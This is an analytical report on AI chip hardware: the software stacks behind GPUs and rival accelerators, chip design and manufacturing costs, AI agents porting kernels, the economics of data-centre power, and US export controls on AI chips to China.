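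Chip makers adapt to the models in turn. Patel and Singh note that Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80, because memory limits language models. Some start-ups now design chips for transformers. Model developers have changed attention several times so that the chip reads less data for each token. Each round of changes makes both the GPU and the transformer harder to replace.

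*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) goes further, claiming that GPU economics made the transformer the easiest choice and that the field mistook this for a discovery about intelligence. Mamba-2 is some evidence against that, since it uses GPU matrix units well and transformers still dominate.

The hardware lottery doesn't explain why analog and optical chips have struggled, since they multiply matrices, the main operation in today's AI models. It matters more for probabilistic and spiking chips, which need kinds of models that few people train.

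### From model code to kernels

Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, where a single line of code multiplies two matrices. Several layers of software then turn that line into work for the chip:

1. The framework looks for a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator in thousands of parallel threads.
2. For common operations, the kernel comes from a library that the chip's maker has tuned.
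3. For other operations, a compiler generates a kernel or an engineer writes one. A good compiler also merges successive steps into one kernel, so that the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to its main memory and read them back.
4. Another compiler translates the kernel into the chip's own instructions.
5. The runtime software reserves memory, copies the data and starts the kernel. If the model is spread over many chips, a communication library moves results between them.

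CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is nearly twenty years old and supplies everything below the framework. Competitors have to provide an equivalent for each part.

| Part | Nvidia (CUDA) | AMD (ROCm) | Huawei (CANN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP | Ascend C |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | rocBLAS | included in CANN |
| Neural-network library | cuDNN | MIOpen | included in CANN |
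| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |

CUDA lets programmers control how threads share work and where data sits in the chip's memory. Using that control well takes expert knowledge of both the algorithm and the chip, which is why *cuPilot* (2025) describes tuning kernels by hand as slow and difficult.

FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step, shows how much this work matters. Patel and Singh report that its first version reached 25–40% of an Nvidia A100's peak speed and its second 50–73%. On the newer H100, the second version reached only about 35%, while a well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. The developers then wrote a third version that uses the H100's new features. Even customers who stay with Nvidia therefore need new kernels when they change chips.

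AMD has made it easy to move PyTorch programs from Nvidia's GPUs to its own. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) describes how a program written for a "cuda" device runs on an AMD GPU without changes. It may not run fast, though. In tests that Patel and Singh cite, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 47% of the 1,307 trillion that AMD advertised. It was slower than Nvidia's H100, even though the H100 has a lower rated speed. Patel and Singh blame AMD's immature software.

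*HipKittens* (2025) supports that explanation. It reports that compilers meant to work on several makers' chips, such as Triton, often fail to reach an AMD GPU's peak speed. The paper's own kernels, written for AMD GPUs, did reach it on a range of AI tasks.

Huawei's software has larger gaps. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes running models from DeepSeek's V4-Flash family on 16 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. When the library had no kernel for an operation, no compiler could generate one while the model ran, so the chip ran the operations one by one, which is slower. The newest parts of the model had the least mature support.

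Patel and Singh call software the largest practical barrier to adopting hardware other than GPUs. They rate the software for Google's TPUs as mature, for AMD's GPUs as improving, for Groq's and Cerebras's chips as moderate, and for optical chips as very immature. The measurements above support their view for digital chips.

They also argue, less convincingly, that immature software holds back optical and brain-inspired chips more than a lack of capability does. Their own comparison lists low precision, conversion overhead and the absence of optical memory as the main limits of optical chips, and a better compiler would fix none of these. Software is an additional problem for optical chip companies. Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, writes that moving to optical processors means rewriting the software, checking numerical precision and redesigning how operators deploy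 models, and that no optical company has yet solved this at scale.

### Paying for the design

Hooker put the usual cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million. The work lasts two to three years, and in that time binary chips become two to three times as efficient. The cost figure dates from 2019, and designs for the newest factories cost far more. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a 2-nanometre chip costs about $725 million to design, although many designs are simpler than the one it assumes.

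A company pays most of this once, however many chips it sells:

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $72,500 |
| 100,000 | $7,250 |
| 1,000,000 | $725 |

Patel and Singh put the price of an Nvidia B200 at $30,000–40,000. A start-up that sold 10,000 chips would have to charge about twice as much just to recover the cost of the design. It would also have to keep designing new chips, because the main suppliers now release a new accelerator roughly every year.

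Nvidia's own development costs are much higher. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that Blackwell had cost about $10 billion to develop. That is about 1% of the $1 trillion in sales that Nvidia expects from Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2027 (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

### Factories, packaging and memory

Most AI chip companies don't own factories. TSMC budgeted more than $65 billion for its first three plants in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. It can recover that money because many customers use the same process.

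A start-up with a new binary design can use a factory's existing process, but a device that needs unusual materials requires changes to that process, which the factory owner has little reason to make for a small customer. The analog flash chip from IBM and Micron has an advantage because Micron already makes flash memory in volume.

The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory on a base with very fine wiring. Few factories can do this. Patel and Singh report that packaging capacity has repeatedly limited accelerator production. They also cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027.

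Large customers can get memory made to their requirements. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) compares Nvidia's Rubin with AMD's competing MI455X. Rubin has 8 memory stacks and the MI455X has 12, yet their memory speeds are almost the same, at 22 and 23.3 terabytes a second. Nvidia asked the memory makers to run each connection about 40% faster than AMD's. The makers met the request by reworking their chips, which delayed Rubin.

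Even AMD, the second-largest maker of data-centre GPUs, dropped up to a terabyte of slower memory that it had planned to attach to each MI455X. Shan and colleagues think tight supply was the reason. A start-up has much less influence over suppliers than AMD does.

Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, get around the shortage of this memory by instead storing a model's weights in SRAM, the fast but bulky memory on the processor itself.

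### The record of TPUs and start-ups

The first generations of Google's TPU didn't need outside buyers because Google controlled both the software and the demand. It wrote its own compiler, XLA, and its own framework, JAX, and it ran its own services and trained its Gemini models on the chips. Anthropic later began running models on TPUs too, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* reports that the chips now run PyTorch models natively and that Meta uses them in production.

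Amazon has followed a similar path with its Trainium chips. Its Project Rainier cluster has about 500,000 of them, which train and run Anthropic's Claude models. At that volume, even a design cost of $725 million would come to only $1,450 per chip.

Groq had a fast chip but, unlike Google, lacked large internal demand for it. Its early chips had only 230 megabytes of memory each, so a model with 70 billion weights needed about 576 of them. Together they generated about 300 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an H100. In December 2025, Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to license the technology, and Groq's founder and main engineers moved to Nvidia.

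Three months later, Nvidia presented Groq 3 as part of its Vera Rubin platform. The Rubin GPUs process a user's prompt, and the Groq chips then write the answer. The division of work follows from the memory speeds. Take a model with 31 billion weights at 8 bits each:

- One Rubin GPU reads the weights at 22 terabytes a second, which takes 1.4 milliseconds per token.
- Groq 3 chips each read at 150 terabytes a second, which takes 0.2 milliseconds per token even if they work strictly one after another.

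The second figure would allow up to about 4,800 tokens a second. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the racks were in full production and reported 3,400 tokens a second for a model of that size, Google's Gemma 4 31B. A rack of 256 chips holds only 128 gigabytes, so larger models need several racks.

Groq 3 also eases the supply problem, because Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process and it uses no high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that Groq 3 seems to have replaced Rubin CPX, an inference chip Nvidia had announced only six months earlier. Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt Groq 3, says its customers can keep their existing programming interface. Nvidia therefore supplied what Groq lacked, including software and customers, and is selling the chip to supplement GPUs, not replace them.

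Cerebras has stayed independent. It makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it through 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. AMD plans to combine its racks with Cerebras chips, much as Nvidia has done with Groq's.

Graphcore, a British company, also put large amounts of memory on its chips, but it struggled to sell them and never found a customer of that size. The Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

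The successful cases follow the same pattern, as Google, Amazon, Groq and Cerebras each had a very large buyer or owner. The buyers may not have come first, since a good chip attracts buyers. These chips are also all binary, so their makers could use standard factories and exact arithmetic.

Companies with other substrates have had a harder time. Mythic, an American start-up, stores weights as analog charge in flash memory. In 2022 a researcher at NTT Research told VentureBeat that analog electronics like Mythic's were probably the least risky way into analog neural networks. Mythic ran out of money that November. Investors revived it with $13 million in 2023, and it raised $125 million in December 2025, but it has not become a supplier of chips for large language models.

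Lightmatter began with optical processors and now sells Passage, which uses light to connect chips. This market is much easier to enter because the light only has to carry bits, which takes no analog precision, and customers keep their binary processors and nearly all of their software. Patel and Singh likewise expect optics to be useful for connections well before it is useful for computing.

### Porting with AI agents

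AI coding agents rewrote several very large programs in new languages during 2026. They are also suited to rewriting kernels, because they can check the new kernel's output against the original's on any test input and measure its speed with a timer.

Early results were modest. In August 2025, AMD's researchers tested an agent on 30 kernels that experts had already written. It got 19 right, and those ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions.

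*AMDKernelVault* (2026) set a harder task, turning PyTorch code into kernels for AMD GPUs. Code from OpenAI's GPT-5 compiled in 75.5% of cases but was correct in only 24.0%. An 8-billion-weight model trained specially on AMD kernels got 34.0% right. GPT-5 got 87% right when asked to improve kernels that already worked on AMD chips. In a separate test with five levels of difficulty, no model solved any kernel at the hardest level. GPT-5 and the other leading models tested date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

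The best measured case comes from Anthropic, which told investors in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got one of the company's models running on AMD's MI355X GPUs in about three days. Claude had ported or written almost all the kernels. Anthropic estimated that the work would previously have taken 6 to 12 months, or 60 to 120 times as long. It also used to need dozens of engineers.

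The three days covered only prompt processing, for one model, at what Anthropic called a useful level of performance. Anthropic didn't say whether Claude also ported the step that writes the answer, which is usually limited by memory. It also didn't publish a speed comparison with Nvidia, so the result shows that porting has become quick but not that the ported model runs as well as the original. Anthropic may have had reason to present the result favorably, since it was about to sell shares and AMD had agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion in it. But a mistake would also hurt Anthropic, which has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

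Other evidence supports this. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said that one engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on the company's new AMD racks. Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but now give it a great chance if it can solve its remaining problems. Chinese developers are trying the same approach. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes kernels for GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads and was trained on those GPUs.

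Nvidia can use the same tools. Huang says that the company already uses AI heavily to write its kernels and that nobody knows its chips better. If agents improve everyone's kernels, Nvidia could keep some of its lead in speed even as switching to other chips gets easier.

Making kernels quicker to write could also weaken the hardware lottery a little. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of accelerators, suggests that language models could write optimised kernels in a fraction of the time human engineers need. Researchers could then test an unusual model fairly on existing chips, although a model that can't use the matrix units would still be slow.

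An engineer used to need a couple of machines, but can now run dozens of agents that each need chips to test on. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers don't have enough stable GPU clusters for this, and that Nvidia has more than ten times as much capacity for its own development. The MI455X also uses different instructions from the MI355X, so AMD has to test its kernels on both.

A start-up with a few prototypes would have a much worse shortage. If its chip were analog, the agent would also have to work out whether a small error came from its code or from the chip's noise.

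## Would lower energy use pay for a new kind of chip?

Lower electricity bills alone probably wouldn't pay for a new kind of chip. Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI data centre, and GPUs use only part of it, so a GPU that did the same work on a tenth of the power would cut the total cost by less than 4%. Efficiency is worth several times more where the operator can't get more power, because the same site can then sell more computing. Many of the largest sites planned in 2026 face that limit, but they are also short of memory, and some can get more power by buying their own generators.

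### How much electricity AI uses

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at sites built for AI grew by 50%. The agency projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, with consumption at the AI sites tripling. Its November 2026 outlook raises the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, equal to a constant draw of 114 gigawatts (GW), as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports.

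Epoch AI instead adds up the rated power of the AI chips that the major manufacturers have sold and multiplies it by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. This gives about 30 GW for the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It is an upper estimate, since chips don't run at full power all the time.

Forecasters disagree about 2030 mainly because they expect shortages to slow construction by different amounts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extends the recent trend and gets 100 GW for AI data centres in the United States alone. The IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data centres by then, three quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares projections for all American data centres, which range from 383 to 793 TWh, up from about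 180 now. Mytton distrusts the high end because operators have a strong incentive to improve efficiency.

Greater efficiency hasn't reduced AI's total energy use so far. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. A more efficient chip would therefore probably lead to more computing rather than lower total energy use. Its sales would depend on how much the efficiency is worth to the operators who buy it.

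### What a one-gigawatt site costs

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a site filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers, which use Blackwell chips.

To add up-front and running costs together, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one that covers wear and the return investors expect. This yearly cost is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. The total cost of ownership is then $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and servers account for 60% of it.

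The model's inputs give the electricity bill for each megawatt of equipment. The equipment runs at 71% of full power on average, cooling and other losses add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

- 1 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.71 × 1.14 = 7,090 megawatt-hours a year
- 7,090 × $83.40 = $0.59 million a year

Electricity is 7% of the site's yearly cost. If the servers last only three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls below 5%. If they last seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and the share rises to about 8%.

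A high electricity price can double electricity's share of the total cost. The brokerage Bernstein assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site running at full power, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Electricity then costs $1.3 billion a year at a site that costs $35 billion to build. If the building cost is converted to a yearly cost at the same average rate as in Epoch AI's model, electricity is about 15% of the total.

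### What a tenfold saving is worth

Suppose one part of a system accounts for a share f of its total cost, and that part becomes s times cheaper. The rest still costs 1 − f, and the part now costs f/s, so the total falls by:

f − f/s = f × (1 − 1/s)

The saving can't exceed f, however large s gets. If the electricity bill fell tenfold, total cost would fall by 0.07 × 0.9 = 6.3% at Epoch AI's site, and by 0.15 × 0.9 = 13.5% at a site with expensive power. A hundredfold cut in the bill would save another 0.6 points at Epoch AI's site. A device that uses 10,000 times less energy would therefore save a data-centre operator little more money than one that uses ten times less.

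A better GPU can't cut the whole bill tenfold, because much of the power goes elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that for every watt a GPU uses, the rest of its server uses 0.53 watts. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14% to that, and cooling and losses add another 40% when the site is at its peak:

1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts

GPUs therefore draw about 41% of a site's power. If cooling power falls along with the equipment's power use, GPUs that need a tenth of the power would cut the site's consumption by 52%. At Epoch AI's site, that would save about $0.3 billion a year, or 3.6% of the total.

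A new site with lower power use would also need less cooling equipment, fewer transformers and a smaller substation. Epoch AI estimates that everything other than computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, or $1.8 billion a year at the 13% rate. If all of that cost fell in proportion to power use, the more efficient GPU would save a further $0.9 billion a year, 11% of the total. This overestimates the saving, since land and building costs wouldn't fall in proportion. Even so, the equipment for delivering power and removing heat can matter more than the electricity itself.

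### Memory, logic and margins

The same formula shows how little a cheaper processor would save. Epoch AI estimates what the parts of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost in the last quarter of 2025:

| Part | Share of component cost | Total falls if the part becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 63% | 57% |
| Advanced packaging | 15% | 13.5% |
| Logic die (the processor itself) | 13% | 12% |
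| Other parts | 10% | 9% |

Memory's share of the cost was 52% at the start of 2024. Allowing for uncertainty in memory prices, it is now at least 60%, and the logic die's share is at most 16%. Halving the memory cost would save 31.5% of the total, more than twice what a free logic die would save. This favours designs that keep a model's weights in cheaper memory, such as the flash in IBM and Micron's analog chip, though they still need fast memory for users' conversations.

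These are shares of what the parts cost, and customers pay much more than that. Bernstein puts GPUs at 39% of the cost of building a site and Nvidia's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs, at about 70%. The logic die makes up roughly 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.13 = 1.5% of the building cost, while Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29%. A rival that accepts a lower profit can therefore save its customers far more than one that invents a cheaper way to do arithmetic. Bernstein estimates that custom binary chips with margins of about 50% cut the cost of building a site by 19%. Amazon says its Trainium2, also an ordinary binary chip, gives about 30% better performance for the price than comparable GPUs.

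More efficient arithmetic would save even less. Ho and colleagues give a figure of about 150 femtojoules per 16-bit operation. At that rate, an H100 running at full rated speed uses around 150 of its 700 watts, or 21%, on arithmetic. Making the arithmetic ten times more efficient would cut the chip's energy use by 19%, the site's by 11% and the total cost of ownership by 0.8%. The saving is smaller still when fetching the weights takes most of the energy, so computing inside the memory is more promising.

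### When a site can't get more power

All of this assumes that the operator can buy as much electricity as it likes. If the grid connection is fixed, output equals efficiency multiplied by the available power, so a more efficient chip increases what the site can sell. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, applies the same idea to a whole country. It adds that chips should be compared at the same response time, because running them cooler and slower also raises efficiency but delays answers.

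A 1 GW site that rents out computing would bring in $10–12 billion a year, based on the revenue per gigawatt given in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an article from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. For every watt an old GPU uses, the computing equipment uses 1.74 watts in total. If a new GPU matched the old one in speed and price but used a tenth of the power, and the rest of the server stayed the same, that total would fall to 0.84 watts, and the site would have room for 2.07 times as many GPUs.

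Epoch AI puts computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so the additional hardware the operator has to buy costs $32 billion, or $7.7 billion a year at the 24% rate. At $11 billion per gigawatt, the extra revenue is $11.7 billion a year, which leaves $4.0 billion a year after the hardware cost.

| GPU's efficiency gain | Saved on electricity | Saved on electricity and a smaller site, at most | Gained by filling a power-limited site |
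|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 10 times | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Unlimited | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.1 billion |

All figures are yearly. In the tenfold case, filling the site is worth 13 times as much as the electricity saved. The gain from filling the site still levels off as GPUs use less power, because even a GPU that used none would need processors, switches and cooling around it, which draw power.

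The gain also depends heavily on the price of the new hardware. If a GPU that uses a tenth of the energy costs 27% more than the old one for the same amount of computing, the operator saves nothing by switching. A start-up with a small production run could easily have to charge more than that.

The limit is much higher for a company that sells answers from its own leading models. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also from SemiAnalysis, say such sales can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. At that revenue, the company would come out ahead even if the hardware cost seven times as much. But the $100 billion must be a best case. If all 30 GW of AI capacity earned that much, the industry would take in $3 trillion a year, far more than it does. Much of the capacity goes to training, research and cheaper services,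 and some of the revenue pays for the model rather than the hardware.

### Is power the limit in 2026?

Grid capacity is a constraint for many of the biggest new data centres. Those planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than their grids can now support, according to the IEA findings in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre.

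Requests for power overstate the shortage, though, partly because many developers file the same project with several utilities. Pandey and colleagues report that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while approvals over a whole year came to barely more than one gigawatt. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from developers who didn't control the land.

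The price companies pay to avoid waiting is better evidence. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for generators that will supply AI sites directly, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They write that buyers will pay twice as much or accept 30% lower efficiency to get power sooner. Most of this equipment isn't running yet, and Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of American computing capacity to rely on it by the end of the year. The IEA more cautiously expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation at data centres worldwide by 2030. It found that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

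Some analysts doubt that power will hold AI back much. Ostrovsky argues that electricity costs little next to hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Ostrovsky also notes that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt site running in 122 days. A December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

The generators also limit how much efficiency is worth. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a 1 GW site costs about $5 billion. Spread over the plant's life, as a building's cost would be, that is $0.65 billion a year. If the fuel and upkeep cost about as much as grid electricity, power's share of the site's total cost rises from 7% to about 14%, and a GPU that uses a tenth of the power saves about 7% of the total. On-site power is often more expensive than that, and the IEA calculates that a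 site relying on its own gas plant must build 30–70% more capacity than it needs. Even so, an operator who can get generators within a reasonable time won't pay as much for efficiency as one who can't get power at all.

The large gains in the table therefore last only as long as the wait for power. Pandey and colleagues report delivery times of 18 to 36 months for a common type of gas turbine, and air permits can take a year or more. A company that starts designing a chip today will need at least as long to bring it to market, so it would benefit only if the power shortage lasts. The IEA expects the shortage to last for some years.

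Existing data centres have a fixed power connection, but their owners can raise output by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. For now the obvious replacement is the next GPU, because binary chips become about 40% more efficient each year and do not need as much new software as a new kind of chip would.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks alongside the turbines, transformers and grid connections needed to supply power. An operator who doubles the number of GPUs at a site needs twice as much high-bandwidth memory, which may be impossible to buy. The most valuable new chip in 2026 would therefore save power and, like Groq's chips, do without that memory.

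### Phones and sensors

Energy from a battery is worth far more than the same energy from the grid. A common coin cell holds about 0.7 watt-hours, which would cost less than a hundredth of a cent at data-centre prices. A sensor that monitors a machine for sounds of failure and draws one thousandth of a watt would drain the cell in 28 days. At a tenth of the power, the cell would last nine months. The saving in electricity is negligible, but the owner avoids nine visits to replace the battery in that time.

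The formula still applies, with battery life in place of money. If the AI chip uses 90% of a sensor's energy, a chip ten times as efficient cuts the sensor's total use by 81%. If a phone uses a fifth of its battery for AI and the rest for the screen, radio and other functions, the same improvement cuts the total by 18%. Efficiency also matters in phones because they have no fan and can't give off more than a few watts for long without becoming too hot to hold.

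Sensor makers need small networks that rarely change, which suits analog and spiking chips, but they pay much less per chip. A company that earned $2 on each chip would have to sell more than 360 million to recover the $725 million that a 2-nanometre design can cost, so it would need to use an older, cheaper manufacturing process.

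## What happened when governments restricted chips by performance?

US limits on chip performance have kept Chinese companies short of AI computing power, but Chinese models are still only some months behind American ones. Nvidia responded to each new limit with a chip that fell just under it, and the US government reversed its policy several times in 2025 and 2026. Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall by using smuggled chips and renting foreign data centres. China now also restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips, to protect its own chip makers.

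### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States had restricted computers by speed before. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 it set the limit for civilian buyers in those countries at 7,000 MTOPS. By January 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 15 months.

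The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as powerful enough for the government to class it as a weapon. Buyers could also connect many ordinary machines to do the work of one large one. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the controls ineffective.

AI accelerators are easier to restrict because they aren't in every home and few factories can make them. The main limit hasn't changed since 2022, while the best chips have become about 28 times faster by the same measure.

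### The limits of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, which it normally refused. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which in practice includes TSMC's. The same rules restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

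The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which takes the highest result over all number formats:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

Nvidia's H100 does 495 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, above the limit of 4,800. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately.

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it reached that limit and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, without reducing how much arithmetic the chip could do, and sold it to China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, whose Chinese version was the H800.

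Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model, but good software can make up for much of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own kernels to move data between the chips.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed and added performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so the H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of 19.5. The new measure stops a maker from avoiding the limit by selling smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,960, but its density would still be 19.5, far above the limit of 5.92 for chips of that size. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make it harder for chips to reach China indirectly.

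A lower tier of rules covered slower chips, with limits that depended on density. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below those limits. It does 74 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. Its density is 2.9, and the rules covered chips of that density only if their TPP was 2,400 or more. Nvidia also cut the TPP of its top gaming card from 5,285 to 4,708 for Chinese buyers.

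| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Case by case from January 2026 |

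Neither TPP nor density takes account of memory, which limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, and the H100 at 3.35. For a model with 31 billion weights at 8 bits each, the H20 needs 7.8 milliseconds to read the weights for one token, and the H100 needs 9.3. The H20 could therefore write an answer for a single user faster, even though it does only 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100.

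In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS issues concurrent rules*. The controls made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own accelerators but didn't stop sales of the H20, whose memory Nvidia had already attached.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS published a much broader rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its main parts:

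- Sellers would need a licence to export advanced chips to any country.
- Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, were exempt.
- Most other countries could buy chips up to a national cap, equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.
- Any single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s.

Chip companies and several allied governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS didn't formally withdraw the rule until November 2026.

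### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed so that it wouldn't need one. The change cost Nvidia $5.5 billion and AMD, which had a similar chip, about $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. Three months later the government told both companies that it would grant the licences. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in trade talks in which the United States also wanted rare-earth minerals from China. Officials had earlier insisted that the restrictions weren't up for discussion.

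On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the H100's successor, to China. The government would take a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The licensing rule that followed in January 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second (BIS, 2026). AMD's MI325X falls under both limits, with a TPP of 1,307 × 16 = 20,912 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second. In earlier years Nvidia had designed new chips to comply with the limits, but this time BIS seems to have chosen limits that existing chips already met. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of 36,000, still could not be sold to China.

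The rule caps the volume sold to China at half of what the maker sells in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. At a House hearing that week, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programmes, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

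### Approved but not delivered

Chip makers asked for licences to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them. The figures come from licensing records that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, made public in November (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives some of the quantities:

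| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |

By May, none of the approved chips had shipped. In July a US official told Congress that exports had begun but were minimal, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Those shipments make up 2.3% of the approved total. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

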